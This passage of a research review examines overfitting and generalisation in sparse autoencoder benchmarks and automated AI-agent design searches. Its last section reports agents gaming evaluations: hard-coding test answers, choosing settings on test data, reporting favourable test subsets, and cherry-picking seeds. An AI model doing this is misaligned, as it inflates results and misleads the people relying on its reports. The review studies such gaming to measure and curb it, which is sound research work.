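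### Why actual overfitting may be much smaller

A standard SAE trains without the probe labels, so information from the benchmark can reach the next SAE only through the designer's choices, such as the sparsity penalty or the number of nested dictionaries. By contrast, a classifier trained directly on the same labels could memorise thousands of them.

These choices also give a designer little control over individual concepts. To overfit to 35 concepts, a designer would need a setting that improves latents for nurses, French text and five-star reviews without improving latents for most other concepts. No obvious setting of a TopK rule does that. If most changes help or harm nearly all concepts alike, $\tau$ is small, and the average over tasks is almost as precise as the reseed noise suggests. The limits of 0.27 and 0.49 are for the worst possible relationship between settings and concepts.

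Some settings could still favour a whole type of concept. Nearly all of the original 35 tasks concern broad properties of a passage, such as its topic, its language or the profession it describes. Matryoshka training encourages the earliest latents to learn general concepts, which may help on this kind of task. The gain would then hold on new professions and languages, but it might not hold on narrower concepts. Such a distribution gap would exist even if nobody had tuned a Matryoshka SAE on the benchmark.

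The protection also depends on keeping labels out of SAE training. Malandri and colleagues' probe-guided design adds labelled concepts to the training loss. If a benchmark tests some of the same concepts, training can encode information about them directly in the SAE's millions of weights, and a limit on overfitting that counts only the designer's choices no longer applies.

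## Do gains made by human designers on these benchmarks hold up elsewhere?

No published study seems to have drawn new texts and labels for SAEBench and re-ranked the existing SAE designs on them. The evidence comes from comparisons researchers made for other reasons, with other models, data or metrics. If a design's lead shrinks in one of these comparisons, the original lead may have come from chance, from fitting the test items, from fitting one model or layer, or from a metric that measures the wrong thing. Few of the comparisons can distinguish between all four explanations, but several make one or two of them unlikely.

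### The tuning for reconstruction

Before SAEBench, designers mostly competed on reconstruction at a given sparsity. In Karvonen and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B results, most of the differences in reconstruction between SAE designs nearly disappeared between 100 and 500 active latents. With fewer than 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU SAEs. Gated SAEs decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and P-annealing changes the sparsity penalty during training.

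The SAEs ranked differently on other metrics. P-annealing SAEs consistently did better than Gated SAEs on absorption, though they reconstructed worse. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction but first on five other metrics. ReLU SAEs, which reconstructed worst, had the best one-latent probing scores when more than 200 latents were active.

Still, all six newer designs beat ReLU on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. They were therefore better in general, but reconstruction couldn't show which of them was best.

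The most likely fault here is that the metric measures the wrong thing, since users of SAEs only partly care about reconstruction. The gains in reconstruction were real. Reconstruction needs no labels, so designers can test it on as much text as they like, which leaves little room for overfitting to particular items. The reconstruction trends were also the same on Pythia-160M as on Gemma-2-2B, and reconstruction error was among the most stable scores in Chanin's audit.

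*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a more extreme case in artificial data. Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before selecting the next. Of the five designs tested, these SAEs reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, improved the SAEs' reconstructions but worsened their match with the true features. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features to lower their error.

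An SAE's reconstruction can also appear to converge before its dictionary does. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs trained from different random seeds. With limited training, reconstruction appeared to have converged, but the similarity between the dictionaries was within 1.5% of the level expected from random ones.

### How Matryoshka SAEs did in other tests

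Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known success on SAEBench's newer metrics, and several groups have since tested them in other ways. Bussmann and colleagues designed them to prevent feature absorption, and some of their evidence doesn't depend on SAEBench. They built a toy dataset whose features formed a tree, so that a "child" feature could occur only with its "parent". An ordinary SAE's parent latent turned off whenever a child feature was active, while a Matryoshka SAE's stayed on.

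Absorption also occurred with a small language model trained on children's stories. When a larger SAE had a separate latent for the name "Lily", its latent for female words no longer responded to that name. Absorption, the fault that Matryoshka SAEs address, is therefore not specific to SAEBench's texts.

Adam Karvonen, who co-led SAEBench, and Neel Nanda, who helped supervise it, also wrote the Matryoshka paper with two others. So some of the people who decided what the benchmark would measure were also working on what the design would fix. This isn't improper, since researchers already knew about absorption and anyone can download the SAEs and the code. But a good absorption score mainly confirms that the design does what its designers built it to do.

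The lead of Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B was also limited from the start. It was clearest between 40 and 200 active latents, and above 200 they were often no better than other SAEs. On Pythia-160M, they had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weak grasp of the tested concepts, which is plausible, but the result would be the same if the design suited only the chosen layer of Gemma. SCR used the same biographies and reviews for both models, so the missing advantage is weak evidence that the design was overfitted to those texts.

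#### Results on artificial data

SynthSAEBench shares no texts or labels with SAEBench, so a design can't do well on it just by suiting the particular biographies in SAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design from five random seeds at each of several sparsity levels. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best and detected them most accurately, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.) As on Gemma, they did this despite poor reconstruction.

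The artificial data does favour Matryoshka SAEs in one respect, because they were designed for hierarchies of features. About two thirds of the data's 16,384 features belong to trees in which a child can occur only with its parent. Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their lead when the experimenters changed the depth of the trees and several other settings. But plain ReLU SAEs matched the true directions best when a feature's strength varied greatly from one occurrence to the next.

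*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, which introduces a newer design called BeFOND, reports two further tests on the same benchmark. One varied the number of dimensions that hold the features while keeping the number of features constant. At the standard 768 dimensions, Matryoshka SAEs had an average match of 0.756 with the true features, compared with 0.745 for JumpReLU. Matryoshka SAEs also led at 1,024 dimensions, but JumpReLU led at the other four sizes, for example by 0.739 to 0.671 at 1,536 dimensions. Matryoshka's lead on the standard version therefore depends partly on the number of dimensions that the benchmark's designers happened to choose.

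The other test gave each SAE as many latents as there were true features. The Matryoshka SAEs' average match fell to 0.583, below the 0.651 of plain ReLU SAEs, and nearly a third of the Matryoshka latents were dead. A modified training recipe, which revived dead latents and let more latents be active, raised the match to 0.841. With their own modified recipes, BatchTopK reached 0.812 and JumpReLU 0.861, though each of these figures comes from a single seed. Changing the recipe affected the scores far more than changing the design did.

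*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with no hierarchy, made of 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

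These features also overlap much more than those in SynthSAEBench. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction, a typical feature's similarity to its closest neighbour should be roughly 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The two results are compatible because a design can be good at separating general concepts from specific ones but poor at separating unrelated concepts that lie close together. Nobody knows which kind of artificial data is more like a language model's activations.

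#### Back on Gemma

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* also compares Matryoshka with BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. On the 113 probing tasks, their one-latent accuracies were within 0.002 of each other at all four dictionary sizes. On RAVEL, BatchTopK was ahead by 0.005 to 0.012 at the three larger sizes. Matryoshka's apparent loss of its advantage may be due to the training and sparsity settings. The SAEs had only a tenth of the usual training, and the best settings had target L0 values between 200 and 800, which is mostly the range where Karvonen and colleagues had already found that Matryoshka SAEs often have no advantage.

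| Test | Result for Matryoshka SAEs | Fault that a lost lead could show |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | First on five of eight metrics | None (the original lead) |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Pythia-160M | No advantage on SCR | Fitting one model |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Gemma-2-2B | Level with BatchTopK on probing, slightly behind on RAVEL at larger sizes | Fitting the original probing tasks, or noise; the sparsity and training length also changed |
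| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, standard artificial data | Best at matching and detecting features | None (the lead held) |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, artificial data with other settings | Ahead of JumpReLU at two of six sizes; below ReLU at full width until the recipe changed | Fitting one configuration |
| Korznikov and colleagues, artificial data without hierarchy | Level with BatchTopK and JumpReLU, far behind TopK | Metrics that reward handling hierarchy more than recovering features |

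Not all of these checks are fully independent, because Chanin helped build SAEBench and is an author of both SynthSAEBench and the BeFOND paper. Matryoshka SAEs seem better at keeping a general concept intact when specific cases of it also have their own latents, but they are not clearly the best design overall.

Later researchers have still adopted the design. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on selecting data for vision models, trains ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, all with the Matryoshka loss, so it doesn't compare them with SAEs trained without that loss. Adoption is also weak evidence of quality, because researchers may choose a design for its benchmark scores.

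### Comparisons with plain probes and random directions

A different kind of check compares SAEs with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs didn't consistently beat ordinary probes across 113 datasets. On SynthSAEBench, SAEs did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, which detected the features with an average F1 of 0.974. Every feature in that benchmark is a single direction by construction, so odd test texts or unusually complicated concepts can't explain the gap. However, the classifiers were trained with labels, which the SAEs didn't have.

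Korznikov and colleagues also cite negative results from Google DeepMind (Smith and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that SAEs underperform in practical applications. These results matter to anyone deciding whether to use an SAE, but they provide little evidence about overfitting, because a new design could really improve on the last one and still perform worse than a plain probe.

Korznikov and colleagues then asked how much of an SAE's score depends on what it has learned. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near their random starting values:

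- In the "frozen decoder" version, the dictionary directions were random and never changed.
- In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder's directions stayed random, and training adjusted only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, each dictionary direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above.

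The restricted SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues report a probing score of 0.65 on the same layer of Gemma when the probe uses entries of the raw activation instead of an SAE. The restricted SAEs therefore seem to keep more than half of the fully trained SAEs' probing advantage over raw entries, though the two studies used different SAEs.

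The word "random" makes the result sound stronger than it is. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen version can learn a great deal. The frozen-decoder version has a fully trained encoder, which is the only part that sparse probing tests. The probing gap of 0.03 is slightly smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable for a single pair of SAEs, and most of the comparisons used one training seed.

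The RAVEL result is harder to dismiss because RAVEL does use the decoder. It suggests an SAE can score well on targeted edits without freely learning most of its dictionary directions. Adaptive overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since nobody had tuned the restricted SAEs over many rounds to raise their scores. The result suggests that the metrics only partly measure what researchers want from a dictionary. It also means that real differences between trained designs can change the scores only within a narrow range.

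### New stories, steering and the most active latents

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) is the closest thing to a new set of test items for SAEBench's interpretability score. Gulko, Peng and Kumar had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. For each pair, they measured how differently an SAE's latents respond to the two stories, and how far the response to that subject differs from the average response to all subjects. They added the two measures and compared the sum with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 public SAEs.

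The two benchmarks ordered 70% of pairs of SAEs the same way, compared with 50% by chance, and their rank correlation was 0.55. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for the number of active latents from the new benchmark's scores and tuned the penalty's weight to agree better with SAEBench, which raised the correlation to 0.71. Only 0.55 is a fair estimate of agreement, because they tuned the weight on the same 48 SAEs they used to calculate the 0.71. If overfitting had inflated SAEBench's scores, this tuning would have copied some of that inflation into the new benchmark.

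Even the lower figure is weak evidence about whether small gains between designs are real. The new benchmark changes both the texts and the scoring method, so we can't tell which change caused any disagreement. The SAEs tested also differ widely in sparsity, which affects interpretability scores and could produce much of the agreement. Gulko and colleagues left out Matryoshka SAEs because there were no SAEBench interpretability scores for them to compare with.

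In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the same SAEBench score predicts success at steering. Steering means adding a latent's dictionary direction to a model's activations to push its answers towards the latent's concept. The team trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models. A judge model rated the steered answers for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

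Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so the two scores ordered about 65% of pairs of SAEs the same way. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, which is the comparison most like a designer's choice, the average correlation was only 0.17, with a 95% interval that included zero. When the researchers selected the latents most effective for steering, the correlation disappeared.

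Noise must explain some of the weak correlation, because the test used 100 concepts per SAE and scored each on only five instructions. Noisy scores correlate weakly even if the qualities they measure are closely linked. But a designer who raises the interpretability score slightly has little reason to expect better steering. The problem would again be what the metric measures, since even a perfectly accurate interpretability score could fail to predict steering. This study, too, left out Matryoshka SAEs.

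Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, did include them among more than 600 SAEs. They argue that SAEBench's interpretability score is misleading because it weights all latents equally, even though a few account for much of an SAE's activity. They divided latents into four groups by average share of total activation. A language model described each latent, and a judge model used the description to rank three passages by how strongly they should activate the latent.

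The judge got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the most active group and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for guessing. For Matryoshka SAEs, accuracy was 61.6% in the most active group and between 64.5% and 66.5% in the others. BatchTopK SAEs scored almost the same in the most active group (61.5%) and higher in the rest. The Matryoshka loss doesn't appear to make the most active latents easier to describe than BatchTopK's, at least in this collection, where the SAEs also differ in sparsity and other ways.

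One result holds up across different material. P-annealing SAEs scored highest in all four of Zhang and Wang's groups and were one of the two most interpretable designs in CE-Bench, in line with their SAEBench scores. This is mild evidence that SAEBench's interpretability ranking doesn't depend only on the passages it uses.

### What recent designers tune on

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the Matryoshka design and adds a core of 197 latents, whose encoder directions come from earlier training runs and stay frozen. It compares the result with Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on SAEBench, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 65,000 latents. The Matryoshka design became popular through its scores on this layer, and it is now the starting point for another design tested on the same layer.

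The paper controls for a different problem, a mismatch in sparsity. In the main version, the new SAEs have more active latents than a Matryoshka SAE with the same nominal setting, because the core latents are exempt from the sparsity limit. The researchers also trained a version that applies the limit to every latent, and found similar trends.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* handles seeds better. It averages results over three training seeds for BeFOND and five for each older design. The experimenters narrowed down the sparsity settings for BatchTopK and Matryoshka in a pilot run, using a seed that they left out of the final results, and then chose between the remaining settings by benchmark score. With only two settings to choose from and five seeds for each, this choice should raise the older designs' probing scores by less than 0.001, and any increase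 puts BeFOND at a disadvantage.

The pilot and the final runs use the same 113 tasks, so designers can still fit their settings to those tasks, even though a separate pilot seed prevents them from choosing a setting because of one lucky training run. BeFOND also has its own settings, several of which differ between dictionary sizes. If its designers chose those settings by benchmark score, the choice would favour BeFOND, and the pilot for the older designs wouldn't correct for that.

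At the largest dictionary size, BeFOND had a one-latent accuracy of 0.789, and Matryoshka had 0.774. Each figure has a standard deviation of 0.002 across seeds, so the 1.5-point lead is about ten standard errors and can't be luck in training. It is less certain to extend to other concepts. If the true gain varies between concepts with a standard deviation of four points, and the 113 tasks are equivalent to about 30 independent ones, the lead is only about two standard errors, before any correction for selection.

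The lead also depends on how the probes are scored. On AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, BeFOND trailed an older design at three of the four dictionary sizes and led by only 0.002 at the largest. The paper reports these figures, but its main graph shows accuracy. BeFOND's lead on RAVEL is much larger, at 0.827 to 0.748 for the next best design with the same amount of training, and it holds at every size.

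Even critical studies often use few training seeds. Korznikov and colleagues trained three seeds at one sparsity level and one seed elsewhere. Chanin compared four deliberately different SAEs, each trained with one seed. Using few seeds is understandable, since one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs takes about 12 hours to train on a data-centre graphics card. But a single training run may then decide which of two similar designs looks better.

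### Real gains or selection?

The evidence that the gains are real is strongest for large improvements with a known mechanism, such as those from Matryoshka SAEs. Researchers had described absorption before these SAEs existed, the nested loss gives a clear reason to expect less of it, and the toy data confirmed that expectation. The 30% to 40% margin on SCR is also much too large to be luck. By Chanin's noise figures, picking the best of 100 equally good designs would raise the score by only about 11% to 16%. SAEBench was also new when Matryoshka SAEs first did well on it, so the field as a whole had had little time to adapt to its items.

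Selection is a more convincing explanation for small leads. In the tests on new material, the ranking of the better designs often changed with the model, the sparsity, the training recipe or the number of dimensions. Designers can choose all of these and the metrics, and a paper normally presents the combination that worked. Published gains can therefore be too large on average even if every designer is honest.

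But the changes in order don't prove selection either, because real gains can also be specific to certain conditions. Let $g$ be one design's lead over another on SAEBench and $g'$ its lead in a later test, measured on the same scale. The loss can be written as

$$g - g' = A + N + D + M,$$

where $A$ is the part of the original lead that came from fitting the reused test items, $N$ is the effect of noise in the two tests, $D$ is the effect of changing the model, layer or training conditions, and $M$ is the effect of measuring something different. Each later test supplies at most one number, the total. On Pythia-160M, for instance, the SCR lead may have vanished entirely because of $D$. Between SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, the scales differ, so even the total is undefined.

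More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this. If a design loses its lead on ten other models, researchers learn that the lead was limited in scope, but not whether it would have held for Gemma on new biographies. Even if the lead persists, the design could be better in general and still have an inflated score on the benchmark used to tune it. To estimate $A$, researchers would have to keep the SAEs, the model and the metric the same, change only the test items, and run enough seeds to make $N$ small.

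## What happens when an AI agent searches for designs against a benchmark?

An AI agent can propose a change to an SAE, train it, read the score and decide what to try next, all without a human. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do this on the artificial benchmark SynthSAEBench. In about two days, the best score rose to roughly that of classifiers trained with labels, but Chanin couldn't show that the new design helps on language models. Other groups have run similar searches for other kinds of software and kept a final test hidden from the agent. Much of the gain usually remained on that test, although it was sometimes smaller than the gain measured during the search.

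### A benchmark with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench from 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The benchmark's generator produces an activation by adding up the features that are present:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if the feature is absent) and $b$ is a fixed offset. On average 34 features are present at once. The most common one occurs in about 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%. Some features tend to occur together. Among features that share a parent, only one can be present at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

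The SAEs deliberately have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

Two scores measure how well an SAE has found the features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests the decoder. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity within pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

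where $w_j$ is the dictionary direction of latent $j$. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature that its direction matches best, and measures how accurately the latent switches on and off with that feature.

The generator makes about 300,000 activations per second, so a design can't overfit to particular activations as it might to particular biographies in SAEBench. But the standard version always uses the same feature directions, frequencies and trees, so a design could overfit to those.

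### How Claude redesigned the SAE

Chanin ran Claude Opus 4.6 on a server, where a program repeatedly prompted it to follow the instructions in a task file. In each round, which Chanin calls a sprint, Claude picked an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. It could read the reports from earlier sprints. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas in the task file while the loop was running. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

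The Matryoshka SAE had an F1 of 0.88. The agent's designs reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, about level with logistic regression. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The final design combined five changes to a Matryoshka SAE.

| Change | What it does | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Falling number of active latents | Training starts with more active latents than the target and reduces the number steadily | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
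| Partly separated nested dictionaries | Errors of the middle-sized dictionaries no longer affect the smaller ones, but the full SAE's error still does | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
| LISTA encoder | Corrects the first guess about which latents should be active | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| TERM loss | Gives slightly more weight to activations that the SAE reconstructs badly | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
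| Sorting by frequency | Moves the most often active latents into the smallest dictionaries | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

Only two of the five ideas were Claude's own, and Chanin describes the gain from one of them, TERM, as very minor. A commenter pointed out that an earlier set of SAEs, Llama Scope, had also reduced the number of active latents during training. Claude's main contribution was to find, combine and test existing ideas quickly.

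The MCC of Claude's design is better than it looks, because it covers about two thirds of the distance between the old score and what seems to be the practical limit of about 0.87. Chanin got that figure by training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activations, which is like giving the SAE a perfect encoder. The decoder scored no higher because, with too few latents, it lowers its error by mixing missing features into the directions it has.

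The logistic regression score of 0.974 is not a limit of the same kind. It averages over the 4,096 most common features, whereas an SAE's F1 averages over whichever features its latents happen to match. A reader of the post had set Claude agents on the same task two weeks earlier and reached 0.989 with a different method. After the SAE has chosen its active latents, that method checks whether each one is needed by computing

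$$s_i = r \cdot w_i + h_i \|w_i\|^2,$$

where $r$ is the remaining reconstruction error and $h_i$ is the latent's value. This measures how much of the activation would point along the latent's direction if that latent were removed. When $s_i$ is below a threshold, the method sets the latent to zero. It removed about a third of the active latents. The reader hadn't tried it on SAEBench either.

### What the LISTA encoder does

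An ordinary SAE encoder decides in a single step which latents are active. Older methods for the same mathematical problem work in rounds: they guess which features are present, look at what the guess fails to explain, and adjust it. LISTA, the method in the 2010 paper, trains a neural network to approximate this process in fewer rounds. Claude turned it into an SAE encoder with one round of correction:

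$$z = W_E(x - b_D) + b_E, \qquad h = \text{TopK}(z),$$

$$r = x - b_D - W_D h, \qquad h' = \text{TopK}(z + \eta W_E r).$$

The first line is a normal SAE encoder, with TopK standing for the BatchTopK rule. The second line computes the error $r$ of the first reconstruction and passes it through the same encoder. It then adds a fraction $\eta$ of the result to the original values and selects the latents again. Claude found that $\eta = 0.3$ worked best.

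Suppose a document contains legal text with strength 5 and a date with strength 2. As in the toy SAE of the first section, the directions for French and legal text have an overlap of 0.6. The date's direction is at right angles to both. If the encoder uses these directions, the first values are 5 for legal text, 3 for French and 2 for the date. An SAE that keeps the two largest latents then picks legal text and French, although the document contains no French.

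This first reconstruction has 3 units too much French and is missing the 2 units of the date. Passing the error through the encoder gives −1.8 for legal, −3 for French and 2 for the date. Adding 30% of these to the earlier values gives 4.46, 2.1 and 2.6, so the SAE now correctly keeps legal and the date.

Adding more correction, through more than three rounds, a learned $\eta$ or separate encoder weights for each round, made the SAE explain more of the variance but follow the true features less well. Chanin suspects that such encoders exploit correlations between features and accidental overlaps between their directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same pattern in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one at a time.

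A likely reason is that a plain encoder computes each latent from one fixed direction, so the latent has to stand for something that recurs. An encoder with many rounds can search for any combination of latents that adds up to the current activation. Three quarters of the features in SynthSAEBench have no latent of their own. If one of these features is present and points partly along the French direction, extra rounds can switch on the French latent to reduce the error. This improves the reconstruction but makes the French latent less reliable.

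F1 and MCC expose this fault on artificial data, but on a language model a designer might see only the better reconstruction.

### Does the new design help on language models?

Chanin tested the changes with SAEBench and got no decisive result. The LISTA encoder with $\eta = 0.3$ seemed to break on language models, and with smaller values Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. In some cases TPP rose while SCR fell, but this is weak evidence about the design because both metrics did poorly in Chanin's audit of SAEBench. Chanin thinks sorting by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but proving it would take many more SAEs. A proper test of one change needs several seeds and several sparsity levels, and can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

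The trouble with $\eta$ may come from tuning it on one artificial model. The best amount of correction should depend on how much the features overlap, because overlap causes the false activations that the extra round removes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose an overlap that they estimate would match a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the right setting for a real model.

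Chanin also suspected over-tuning, writing that Claude had probably "hill-climbed a bit too much on that specific model". Chanin next planned a suite of artificial models with different properties. The results may well change on these models, since in the BeFOND paper changing the number of dimensions was enough to put JumpReLU SAEs ahead of Matryoshka SAEs.

### Was the agent climbing noise?

A commenter objected that the loop had optimised directly on the evaluation. They suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise, because AI systems can try far more ideas than people can. The commenter cited automated experiments by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the last listed improvement was a change of random seed.

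Chanin largely agreed, and said there was probably a lot of noise-climbing in the SAE experiment too, but argued that such a search is worth running even if 90% of its output is noise, as long as the rest contains a real insight or inspires a new idea. That is a good reason to use agents to generate ideas, but not to trust the final score, since lucky changes raise it along with good ones.

The critic's point is weaker for the main result than for small changes such as TERM. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design from five seeds, the spread in F1 and MCC was too small to see on their graphs for most designs. At 20 minutes each, one graphics card can train at most 72 SAEs a day, so a two-day search would cover fewer than 150. The luckiest of 150 equally good designs should be only about 2.6 standard deviations above average, which is far too little to explain a rise of 0.09. The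 reader's separate search also found a large gain in a different way.

The gain on SynthSAEBench is therefore almost certainly real, but it may be specific to that benchmark. The design could suit the particular feature directions, which would be adaptive overfitting in the strict sense. This seems unlikely, because all five changes follow general rules and none refers to an individual feature. The design more plausibly suits the benchmark's settings, such as the overlap, the frequencies and the depth of the trees. That would be a distribution gap, and testing on new random directions with the same settings wouldn't reveal it.

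### How much of a gain survives a separate test?

The critic had worked on a search that did keep separate test data, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for better probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. One large run produced about 2,500 probe designs and scored them on validation data. The researchers then took two designs from the record of best validation scores, one from fairly early in the run and one from the end, and tested both on prompts that were in neither the training nor the validation data.

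The validation error dropped sharply early in the run. Kramár and colleagues believe that much of this drop came from "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happen to do better on the chosen metric. The test error improved less than the validation curve suggested. To reduce the problem, they evaluated each design by training it from several seeds. The search still closed about half of the gap in test error between the original probe and a perfect one.

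The search and test data weren't completely separate, because the search feedback included some very long prompts of a kind that the main experiments reserved for testing. The largest improvement was on attacks hidden in such prompts. The original design missed 88% of them and the final one missed 5%. Kramár and colleagues think this leak had a small effect, since the new design also performed strongly on a different model with different data.

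They also measured how much choosing a lucky seed improves a probe. They trained each probe design from 100 seeds and chose the copy with the lowest validation loss. Its test loss was, on average, 0.008 lower than that of the copy with the median validation loss. Choosing the copy with the lowest test loss would have given an apparent gain of about 0.021 by their figures, nearly three times as much. Some of that difference could be real, because the test data differ in kind from the validation data. But a designer with only one dataset would report the larger gain and couldn't tell how much of it was real.

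*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a wider range of searches. Six research agents each attempted 18 machine-learning tasks three times, for a total of 324 runs of 100 experiments each. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end of each run, the software tested the version with the best validation score once, on data that had given the agent no feedback.

The agents' average improvement on the test data ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 normally covers a metric's whole range. The average difference between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, or 13% to 30% of each agent's test gain. The simplest agent is the closest to the usual SAE design loop because it keeps a change only if the validation score rises. Its test gain was 0.192, and its average difference was 0.033.

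These differences are probably larger than the average overfitting. Zou and colleagues report absolute values, so a run that did better on test data than on validation data adds to the average just like one that did worse. The differences also include sampling error. However, the scale counts any result below the starting point as zero, which understates the worst failures.

### What agents do when they can see the test

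Results are much less trustworthy when no test data is hidden from the agent. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that identifies Quran verses in error-filled speech transcripts. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings throughout, and the failure report printed the correct verses.

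Codex reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude. But the final Codex programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while the Claude programs contained none. At least one Codex program also matched a particular garbled transcript to its answer.

In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues gave the agents 151 recordings to work with and kept 107 hidden for a final test. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told the agents about the hidden test and isolated the runs from one another. No program in this study contained memorised answers, but the researchers can't say which of the four changes was responsible.

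The errors were still higher on the hidden recordings, by 0.05 on average for Claude and 0.23 for Codex. Most of Codex's gap came from a single recording that wasn't a recitation. One Codex program wrongly found verses in it, and because the test had only two such recordings, this mistake added 0.5 to the error. Without it, Codex's average gap would be about 0.06, close to Claude's.

Excluding that part of the score, Codex's programs had lower error on the hidden recordings (0.085 compared with 0.121). Its extra tuning had inflated its own scores without making the programs worse. The best available design can therefore have an inflated score, so overfitting alone isn't a reason to reject it.

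In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem when they gave agents unmodified published scientific code and data. In 5 of 12 pilot tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation, for example by using test data to choose settings or by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set. The researchers then built a stricter version with 20 benchmarks, in which the agents could use only training and validation data. A separate agent ran the final test, and another checked the record for misconduct and flagged no runs.

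On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one of the four agents beat the published best result. This is weak evidence of better designs, because four agents have four chances to be lucky. If all four agents' models were no better than the published one and had independent errors of the same size, at least one would still beat it on about 16 of the 20 benchmarks. The results for a single agent are better evidence. Claude Opus beat the published result on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, with an average improvement of 10.4% across all 20.

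Anthropic's first automated alignment researchers worked with less separation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the task of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Results were scored on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the weak model and 1 means matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days.

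The agents never saw the test labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues report that one way the agents gamed the score was by repeatedly cherry-picking random seeds. The 0.97 therefore comes from a heavily reused test set. When the researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding data, one worked on both and the other only on mathematics. They also tried one of the stronger ideas on a production model, but the gain was within the noise. The change of data or model could have caused these failures, so they don't show how much of the 0.97 was due to overfitting.

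A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used three levels of evaluation. Agents searched for training methods that reduce faults such as deception or sycophancy, and saw scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault. The researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose between the leading methods, then tested the chosen method with an automated behavioural audit that had not been used to make any choices. For all ten faults, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This confirms that the methods helped, but it doesn't measure how much the visible scores overstated the benefit, because the hidden benchmarks test different material.

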